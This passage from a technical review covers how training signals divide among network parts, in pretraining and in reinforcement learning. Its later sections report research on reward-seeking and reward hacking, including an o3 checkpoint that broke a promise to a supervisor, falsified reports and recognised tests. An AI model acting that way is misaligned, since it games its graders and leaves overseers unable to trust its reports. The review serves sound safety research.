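Studies also disagree somewhat about where the gradient is weakest. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) found that the gradient is larger at the output weights than in the average layer, and that the difference grows with model depth. The paper attributes this to the gradient shrinking as it travels backward through the model, which would leave the early layers with the least. Ahmad and colleagues measured the opposite pattern. Comparing the output weights with the average layer can't show which account is right.

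### Experts that never get a turn

Depth weakens or strengthens the signal, but routing can remove it altogether. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The router gives each expert a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer multiplies the output of each expert that runs by its probability. An expert that doesn't run on a token gets no gradient from it, as with other hard gates.

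Suppose a router gives two experts, A and B, scores of 0.1 and 0, and runs only the one with the higher score. Each expert would output 1, the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error. A's probability is 0.525, so A runs and the layer multiplies its output by that probability to give 0.525. The gradient of the loss is −1.30 for A's output, zero for B's output, −0.62 for A's score and +0.62 for B's score. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, A's output rises to 1.13 and its score lead over B grows from 0.1 to 0.22. A is now closer to the target and more likely to run next time, while B's output is unchanged.

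The loop isn't inevitable. If the target were −3, A's output would have the wrong sign, and the same step would put B ahead by 0.08. But early in training, almost any expert that gets examples becomes more useful than one that doesn't. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google reported that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, which then trained faster and were selected even more often. Unlike in gradient starvation, the experts that aren't selected get no gradient even while the prediction error is large.

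One remedy adds a balancing loss. In Google's Switch Transformer it is

α × N × sum over experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × router's average probability for the expert)

where N is the number of experts and α a small constant. With four experts that get 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, and average probabilities to match, the sum times N is 2.08. With an even split it is 1. The share of tokens is a count and has no slope, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities. With α = 0.01, the slope is 0.028 for the busiest expert's probability and 0.004 for each of the others, which pushes the router away from the busiest one.

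The load-balancing term in a mixture-of-experts model's loss does not depend on how well the busiest expert predicts, and it does not shrink as the prediction error falls. The router is therefore trained for both accurate prediction and an even spread of tokens across experts. These objectives conflict when one expert is the best for most tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, relies mainly on a different remedy. It adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing which experts run, but leaves the bias out when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the bias drops by a fixed amount for experts that received too many tokens and rises for those that received too few. This adjustment isn't computed from the gradient of any loss. The router's weights can still learn from prediction error (DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very small balancing loss), while the bias shifts the choice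 of experts toward those that have received fewer tokens.

Either remedy changes what the experts learn. An expert's effective objective is the average loss over the tokens it receives, so redirecting tokens changes that objective even though the loss on each token stays the same.

### Heads that take over a function

In a network without experts, which parts do which work can still change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. One of the four tasks was completing sentences like the one about Matthew and Robert.

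The attention heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at roughly the same point in small and large models. They appeared during or just before the rise in performance. Individual heads later lost their roles to other heads, but the circuit kept following the same steps. Heads that continue a series, such as Thursday to Friday, did this less and less as training continued, but performance on the task they contributed to did not drop.

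A function can therefore outlast the heads that perform it. The loss depends on whether the network copies the name, and many arrangements of heads do that equally well. Tigges and colleagues tracked behaviour and circuit membership, but not the gradient at each head. The new heads may have begun correcting the error that trained the old ones, or the weights may have drifted between equally good solutions.

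### The claim that syntax masks meaning

*Syntax vs. Semantics* makes a stronger claim about order, that learning syntax suppresses the learning of long-range dependencies, such as the link between a variable and the earlier line of code that defined it. Its argument from steep and shallow directions in the loss explains why these dependencies are learned slowly, but not why learning syntax would suppress them. The paper also makes a second argument, about attention.

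The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's attention score is proportional to the share of attention the token already gets. Suppose a head splits its attention between a semicolon and the relevant variable. If the semicolon's score is higher by 5, the variable gets 0.7% of the attention, and the gradient on its score is about 38 times smaller than if the two tokens had equal shares. This can happen while the prediction error is still large, so the mechanism differs from the one in the explaining-away lemma.

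But the slopes of the scores always add up to zero, so with two tokens, the signal to the semicolon's score is exactly as weak as the signal to the variable's. The head is stuck rather than learning syntax at the expense of meaning, and other heads may not be stuck. The argument also assumes that one token dominates the attention. Other parts of the theory assume that the network starts about equally far from the solution in the steep and shallow directions, and that error signals are unrelated to the noise in the token codes.

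The paper tested the claim on a small transformer trained on artificial code. Blocking the gradient from syntactic tokens made the network learn the dependencies sooner, and so did removing the syntactic markers from the data. Adding noise to the gradients of the variable tokens delayed learning. The blocking result is the strongest evidence for competition, because removing markers also makes the task easier and noise would slow almost any learning.

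The evidence from Pythia-160M, a real language model, is only observational. The paper measured how closely the gradient for the attention weights aligned with a direction that links a variable to its source. The alignment was close to zero at first, jumped briefly at 5,000 steps, and rose steadily from 20,000. This is consistent with suppression by syntax. But the alignment would also be close to zero if the model hadn't started learning the dependency yet, because in a space with so many dimensions the gradient would be nearly perpendicular to this direction.

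The paper also reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with an extra loss that rewards attention to the correct source. Accuracy at filling in missing Python variables rose from 33.5% to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. As evidence of suppression, this result has the same weakness as the attention penalty that Hidajat and colleagues used, since the extra loss itself trains the heads to attend to the correct source.

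### Leftover weights

Some connections in a network seem to serve no function. They arise because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the model has features. Suppose a model writes three features into a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart, and reads each one back along the same direction. Each feature then affects the readings of the other two with a strength of −0.5, even if the features are unrelated.

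In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer at Anthropic. Multiplying out its weight matrices gives the direct effect, called a virtual weight, of every token, position or feature on every other feature or output. The model had about 331 million virtual weights but only 2.9 million real weights.

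The strongest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, but other paths outweigh it, so it does very little. The researchers ranked all virtual weights by their estimated effect on the model's output and removed the least effective 70%. The loss rose by about 0.01 nats, from around 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

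The remaining weights with the largest effects were almost always helpful, though not all of the others were. Within each type of connection, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Training had evidently corrected the connections with large effects and left many of those with small effects uncorrected.

A virtual weight, the connection between two features, is a product of real weights, so training never adjusts it separately. Training updates the shared matrices to improve the connections that affect the loss, and more than a hundred virtual weights change for every real weight. If two features never occur together in training, training doesn't correct the connection between them, however large it becomes. That connection could still affect the output on unusual text where the features do occur together.

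This gives more reason to expect odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs than to expect hidden goals. A learned goal needs many connections that work together, and there is no evident reason for the by-products of squeezing features into a small space to be coordinated. A weak connection can still be useful. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, most of them very slightly.

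The model may also have more debris than normal because it was trained without weight decay on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Larger models may differ too, since a difference of 0.01 nats in loss can matter more when a model is already good.

### Can the parts be separated?

Studying the training signal a circuit receives requires first identifying which weights belong to it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tries to find such parts in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and trains these pieces so that any input needs only a few of them. It then searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. This search matters because two pieces that cancel each other out can look unnecessary when removed together, even though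 removing either one alone would change the output.

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) compute a gradient for each input, which shows how to change the weights to move the model's output towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then look for a set of directions in weight space so that each gradient can be rebuilt from only a few of them. In a toy network that represented five features in two dimensions, the method found five directions, one for each feature, though its reconstruction error was 19%.

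This comes close to dividing the gradient by circuit, but the gradients are taken from the finished model and computed by comparing its outputs with each other rather than with the right answers, so they are not the ones that trained the network. One could project the training gradient at earlier checkpoints onto the same directions, but since those directions generally aren't perpendicular, the shares would not add up to the total fall in loss.

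Two results from late 2026 suggest that single neurons may be better units of analysis than researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

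A neuron that responds to cat faces on some inputs and car fronts on others never handles both at once, but its weights still get a single gradient summed over both kinds of example. Anthropic's result therefore makes it easier to interpret what a network is doing on one input, but doesn't separate the training signals that shaped the network. If Cammarata is right, most of the signal to a typical neuron comes from one job. The exceptions are neurons whose positive and negative sides do different things with the same incoming weights. Even then, most computations involve many neurons and attention heads, so the signal to one neuron is only part of the signal to a circuit.

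### What a checkpoint leaves open

Comparing checkpoints can suggest the wrong explanation even when the measurements are good. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time at several points in the training of five models. The layers' ranking by importance was fairly stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. The sizes of the effects of skipping layers changed more, and a fifth of the layers typically accounted for about two thirds of that change.

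In six training runs of Pythia-160M, the share of predictions that changed when a layer was skipped rose from 29% to 37%. Over the same period, the layers' own contribution grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the stream, so skipping a layer caused a larger disturbance. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the disturbance to the same relative size at both checkpoints, its average effect on the output fell slightly, which indicates that the rest of the network had not become more sensitive. In OLMo-2 7B, skipping a layer mattered less at the end of training than at the start.

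Tao and colleagues could separate these explanations because they changed the network's activations. Answering questions about training signals would also require changing the training, which they did not do. A small gradient at a late layer may mean that earlier layers have already removed the error, that the layer's output has little effect on the logits, or that the layer has finished learning its part. All three can produce the same gradient size at a checkpoint. Recording the gradient at every step would show when the signal faded, but not what signal the layer would have received if the other layers had not changed.

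## Reinforcement learning: which traits a reward strengthens

In pretraining, a language model gets a separate loss for every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it writes a whole answer, which can be thousands of tokens long, and gets one score for it. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing praise or blame for an outcome among the steps that led to it. One common training method hardly addresses this problem, giving every step in an answer the same score.

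### One score for every token

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to each prompt. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all answers of probability times reward. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

slope of expected reward = average over sampled answers of (reward × slope of the answer's log-probability)

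This is the policy gradient. It doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so a program that only marks answers right or wrong can provide the reward for training. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability.

Subtracting a constant from all the rewards doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always sum to one and their slopes cancel. It does make the estimate less noisy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage takes the place of its reward. Leaving out a tiny constant, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write it as

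advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, the figures are 2.65 and −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

All the tokens in an answer share one score, but as with cross-entropy, the error signal is small for a token that already had a high probability. Most of the update therefore comes from tokens where the model could easily have chosen a different one.

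Suppose a model praises the user's question, makes a mistake, corrects it and gets the right result. A positive advantage makes all of this more likely, including the praise and the mistake. Components that helped produce those tokens tend to grow stronger whether or not they helped with the result, while components that were active but pushed against the chosen tokens get weaker. Some of these effects cancel out over many answers. If praise is equally common in right and wrong answers to the same prompts, the pushes on it average to about zero. If it is more common in right answers, the model learns to praise more, even if praise does nothing to make the answers right.

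Rewarding a model's final answers also changes the text in which it reasons, because the same weights produce both. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that such training sets no limit on how far the reasoning text can drift from ordinary language.

### The Price equation

Soubki and colleagues derive an exact formula for how a trait spreads during training, where a trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or activations whose frequency can change. Each answer gets a trait score s, for instance 1 if it contains praise and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level is the average of s over the model's answers.

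Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Averaged over the old answers, ω is 1, because the new probabilities also sum to one. The new trait level is the average of ω times the new score, again over the old answers. If the score itself changes by Δs, then

change in trait level = average of (ω × s) − average of s + average of (ω × Δs)

Since ω averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s:

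change in trait level = covariance of ω and s + average of (ω × Δs)

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. The first term, selection, is positive if answers with the trait became more likely. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of a given answer. Whether a text contains praise doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero for traits of the output.

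Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers to a question, two of them right. One update raises the logits of the right answers by 0.2 and lowers those of the wrong ones by 0.2.

| Answer | Right | Contains praise | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | +1 | 0.25 | 0.299 | 1.197 |
| B | Yes | Yes | +1 | 0.25 | 0.299 | 1.197 |
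| C | No | Yes | −1 | 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.803 |
| D | No | No | −1 | 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.803 |

The share of answers with praise rises from 75% to 79.9%. As expected, this increase equals the covariance, (1.197 + 1.197 + 0.803)/4 − 0.75 = 0.049. If training continued until only A and B were left, every answer would contain praise, although the reward never depended on it.

Suppose the trait is instead the strength of some activation, with the same scores, and the update also lowers that activation on answer C from 1 to 0.9. The transmission term is then 0.201 × (−0.1) = −0.020, and the trait level rises by only 0.029.

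The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any update, even a random one. It can't forecast anything by itself, because computing ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore present it as a method of accounting. Experiments can show whether a sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms, and whether traits that nobody rewarded change by much.

### Tests of trait hitchhiking

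Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function doesn't explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common by shifting probability between answers. Similarly, when Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, floppy ears and spotted coats became more common within a few generations.

The first test used a model small enough to compute everything exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and the policy was a table with one adjustable logit for each of the 8,192 combinations. Each combination had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward. Some combinations also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward function was the same. The Price equation reproduced the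 curves.

The effect can be large. If training ended with the model always choosing the best of the 16 actions, a trait that began in 50% of its choices would end in about 83% of them, given an underlying correlation of 0.5 between the trait and quality.

No two answers in this table share a weight, and the trait is only a label that the experimenters attached to some of them. A trait can therefore spread without any circuit for it. In a real network, answers do share weights, so an update that changes one answer also changes answers to other prompts.

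The second test used such a network, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control run, each question came with a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, each with 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times.

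The researchers measured sycophancy on 512 questions with wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named that option and when it named a different wrong one. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price estimate, summed over training, differed from the measured change in sycophancy by less than 0.033.

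The effect is large, but "hitchhiking" may not be the best word for it. In the table, the trait did nothing to earn reward. Here, copying a hint that is right 75% of the time earns a reward 75% of the time, which is a good strategy for a model that can't do the sums. Copying should spread whenever the hints are right more often than the model is by itself. The results fit this if the model's own accuracy was between 25% and 50% early in training. If so, the outcome is more like the CoinRun player that learned to move right, or an image classifier that learned a colour cue, than like floppy ears.

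The group-relative advantage can also keep copying in place once it is common. If the model copies in 90% of its answers, 43% of groups of eight consist only of copies, and at 99%, 92% do. All the answers in such a group get the same reward, so any weights that could do the arithmetic get no signal, even on questions where the hint is wrong. A right answer among seven wrong copies gets a large advantage of 2.65, but this happens less often as copying increases. Unlike in gradient starvation, the errors remain, and the signal disappears because the model no longer produces the right answers that would reveal them.

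### A trait inside the network

In the third test, Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic word problems for 20 steps and tracked the activations of 15 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 12. At the start, five of the features had the strongest positive correlation with reward, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five had almost none. An answer's trait score for a feature was that feature's highest activation in the answer.

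The features with a positive correlation generally rose, and those with a negative correlation generally fell. Both levelled off after three to five steps, though the model's accuracy kept improving. The control features stayed close to their starting levels overall. Estimates from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured change at each step.

The researchers trained only the layers after layer 12, so the weights that compute the features could not change. For any fixed text, the activations at layer 12 stayed exactly the same, which made the transmission term zero. The features became more or less active only because the model wrote different text. An increase in an internal trait therefore does not prove that training strengthened the circuit behind it.

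The restriction also limits how far the test's results apply to ordinary training, where the early layers change too. A feature can then rotate to a different direction in activation space, which lowers a score based on the old direction even though the model still represents the same thing. Soubki and colleagues recommend rechecking such measurements at each checkpoint. A change in the component itself would also show up in the transmission term, which this experiment removed by design.

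One proposal for discouraging unwanted traits is to subtract a penalty proportional to the trait score from the reward. This could work only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

### Common traits have a head start

Forecasting a trait requires a rule for how the reward changes the probabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simple one for GRPO, in which a behaviour gains weight in each batch according to

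gain in log-weight = k × π × Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage and k is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher on average than those without it. Since advantages average zero within a group, Ā is (1 − π) × g, and the gain is proportional to π × (1 − π) × g. A behaviour in half of all answers then gets about 25 times the push of an equally useful one in 1% of them.

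The Beam report's forecasts start from the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The developers found that a behaviour's prevalence at that point gave some indication of the final model's behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could still change that prevalence dramatically. Combining prevalence with the behaviour's advantage under the reward gave more accurate forecasts. The developers compared predicted and actual gains in 318 training runs. This is a harder test than checking the Price equation, because the forecast doesn't use the later model.

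Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same dependence on the starting point as "rich-get-richer dynamics". In the extreme case, a behaviour that never occurs can't be strengthened at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a case close to this limit, where a model has to learn to switch to a different action after its own failures, against habits from its earlier training. The model learned to switch, and did so across different rules, only when the number of successful groups of attempts passed a threshold. Otherwise it kept its old habit. The paper's explanation is that every success, under any rule, strengthened the same mechanism.

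### Why varied training could favor general strategies

If successes on different tasks push on one mechanism, a strategy that works on many tasks should have an advantage over one that works on a single task. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from March 2026, applies this to reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and then acting on it. Suppose a share p of the answers on a task are reward-seeking and earn u on average, and the rest earn v by skills specific to the task. Then

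expected reward = p × u + (1 − p) × v

The model treats p, u and v as quantities that training can change. In the simplest case, with no transfer between tasks, the policy gradient gives

rate of the log-odds of p = p × (1 − p) × (u − v)

rate of the log-odds of v = (1 − p) × v × (1 − v)

If p = 0.01, u = 0.6 and v = 0.3, reward-seeking answers earn twice as much as the others, but the rates are 0.003 for p and 0.21 for v. The task-specific skill therefore improves 70 times as fast. Once v reaches 0.6, both kinds of answer earn the same, so the reward no longer favors reward-seeking. As in the race between pathways, the faster learning has removed the training signal for the slower.

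If N tasks share one tendency towards reward-seeking but each has its own skill, all N tasks push on p, so its rate is N times as high. Solving the equations with u held at 0.6 shows that reward-seeking that starts at 1% needs at least about 125 tasks to reach half of all answers before the skills catch up. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 1,220. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern with its own settings. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training has to be, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

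The number of tasks affects the ratio between the rates of p and v even when the total amount of training is fixed. Dividing that training among N tasks slows p and v by the same factor, so the ratio is still N times its value for one task.

The result depends on assuming that reward-seeking earns more reward than the alternative at first, and that learning it on one task carries over to others better than ordinary skills do. A model that knows what a grader rewards still needs the skill to solve an equation, so reward-seeking may not earn more until the model has that skill. Ordinary skills such as careful arithmetic or checking one's work can also transfer, and the toy model would give them the same boost. *Physics of RL* notes that even unlimited training need not produce reward-seeking, since a model could memorize good actions for every training task. It also warns against taking the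 details seriously before anyone has measured these quantities in real models.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced the successor to this toy model, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026). The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues report that it held up across several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

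The prediction is only about the direction of the pressure. Whether a given model ends up reward-seeking also depends on how common the trait is at the start and how soon other ways of earning the reward catch up. The argument is one version of the behavioral selection model, in which training favors whatever patterns of thought lead to their own reinforcement.

### Measuring reward-seeking

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026) distinguishes the two with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides against faking its test results because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. A model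 can also do both, or neither.

The second case is hard to detect, because the model's behaviour is exactly what its developers wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes its grader rewards and check whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tune two copies of the model, each on about 9,000 synthetic articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents imply, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users prefer loops. The other copy's documents imply the reverse. The researchers then measure how much more often the first copy writes list comprehensions than the second. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means that it follows the users.

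The documents need two opposing parties because an earlier version with only one party failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it started writing list comprehensions. The researchers also used fine-tuning to convey the grader's preference instead of stating it in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test.

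They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

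| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on documents that favored finishing the task, so those documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The documents that described a reward for honesty made it much more honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. The gap also widened between the two checkpoints in a second evaluation, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

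On 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices of style, the gap in favor of the grader also tended to grow during training, though by different amounts. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against each other, which suggests that the increase was specific to the grader rather than a result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed the largest gaps in favor of its own target. A version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark,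 Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports that a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression of how deeply that model had learned to reward-hack.

Models' written reasoning about graders is a poorer guide. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Models also sometimes recognized that they were being tested. In one transcript, the model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice.

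This is good evidence that reward-seeking rose during one training run, but weaker evidence about why. Selection requires that reasoning about graders go along with higher reward on the training tasks, and the study, which compares checkpoints, does not measure this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result that comes closer. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. In that model, the trait helped to earn the reward rather than just rising alongside other traits that did.

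The o3 result may not hold for other models. Olmo 3 is an open model with public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with these checkpoints and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to favor reward-seeking. Its concept of its grader may also be too weak for the documents to affect, or the increase may be specific to how OpenAI trained o3. A single replication attempt can't settle which explanation is right.

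A related trait did grow in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the models wrote that they were probably being tested. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter model. But reward-seeking would mean acting on what the model thinks the grader wants, and a model that mentions being tested more often does not necessarily do that.

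## From different signals to different goals

The studies of reward-seeking measured whole models. The claim that parts of a network acquire goals of their own, because they receive different training signals, is an inference in four steps:

1. The components of a network receive different training signals.
2. Each component comes to fit the signal it receives.
3. It does so by representing an outcome and steering towards it, not by learning a fixed response.
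4. It keeps steering towards that outcome in situations unlike training.

The chain rule implies that parts of a network can receive different gradient signals, and researchers have measured such differences between layers, branches and neurons. Experiments support the claim that different signals can lead to different goals when the parts have separate weights, as the diamond and ghost experts did in the gradient-routing grid. This claim is harder to support for circuits that share weights, because an update can weaken a path whose growth would lower the loss. Even a part with its own weights is trained toward a changing target, because its signal changes as the rest of the network learns.

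The third step doesn't follow from the first two. In Balduzzi's account, a linear unit fits a regression to whatever the other units leave unexplained, and it can do this perfectly without representing any outcome in the world.

### Fixed responses and pursued outcomes

Suppose an agent starts at the bottom left of an open grid, and the reward is always at the top right. One network moves right or up whenever it can. Another represents the reward's location and moves toward it. Both collect every reward during training, so the training reward doesn't distinguish them. If we enlarge the grid and start the agent above and to the right of the reward, the first network moves further away, while the second moves toward the reward.

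By this test, the CoinRun player looks more like the first network. It dodged obstacles skilfully, but after passing through the end wall it kept going right. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" more broadly, to mean any reward function the behaviour appears to optimize, and they say their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Their formal definition compares whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule. They tested it on simulated paths through a small grid. A policy that went to the reward's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation uses only behaviour, so it can't show which part of a network is responsible.

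Other researchers have looked for representations of outcomes inside networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes recovered the goal's location and multi-step plans from a language model agent's activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces information about reward to a small set of neurons, some of which encode expected value while others encode the error in that expectation.

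But a network can represent an outcome without pursuing it. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned to predict recorded behaviour directed at a series of subgoals. Linear probes could partly decode those subgoals, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. But the subgoals were useful for predicting the behaviour whether or not the transformer pursued anything itself. Similarly, the CoinRun critic predicted reward without choosing any moves.

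### Several targets in one maze network

To show that a network pursues a goal, researchers have to change its representation of that goal and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The maze-solving network is still the main case where they have done this at the circuit level.

The network's choice between the cheese and the corner depended on the situation. Mini and colleagues found that cheese attracted the network more when it was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. They describe the pursuit of cheese as activated by seeing it nearby. These findings mostly held across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

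Researchers tested the 11 cheese-tracking channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. They then checked the most likely move at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. This move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

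They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

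If these vectors set the strength of two drives, we would expect adding and subtracting each one to have opposite effects. Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese. Raising a single activation may likewise make the network detect cheese where there is none. The edits may therefore have changed how the network represented the maze, rather than how strongly it pursued any goal.

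The researchers found circuits only for the cheese, so the evidence for a separate part for the corner comes from behaviour and the corner vector. They also studied the network only after training, and nobody knows whether the weights behind the two targets received different signals during training. The case therefore supports the third and fourth steps for a whole policy but doesn't connect them to the first.

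### Does starvation explain a learned proxy?

The fourth step has the most behavioural evidence. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, some trained policies competently pursued a proxy in levels where it differed from the true goal, although training never used the proxy as a reward.

Starvation is a plausible cause in CoinRun. A player that always runs right collects nearly every coin, which leaves little signal for weights that could learn to recognize one. If the coin is elsewhere in some levels, running right fails there, and those levels supply much of the remaining signal, as the examples without the first feature do in the table for u and v. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost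 20% of the level was also enough.

However, a simple preference for easy solutions would predict the same results, because randomly placed coins make running right a worse policy whatever happens to the gradient. Langosco and colleagues did not test starvation directly, which would require either stopping the running-right behaviour from collecting the reward or measuring the gradient at weights that respond to coins.

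Another of their experiments needs a different explanation. The player collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the player went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Collecting keys was part of the best strategy in training, so it hadn't displaced a better one. The researchers suggest that keys became a target because they came more often than the reward and were correlated with it.

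*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that an existing preference can hold back a new one. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object. They tested 108 such agents on every pair of objects from a set of 24, recording which object the agent reached first. The preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 90% of the rest.

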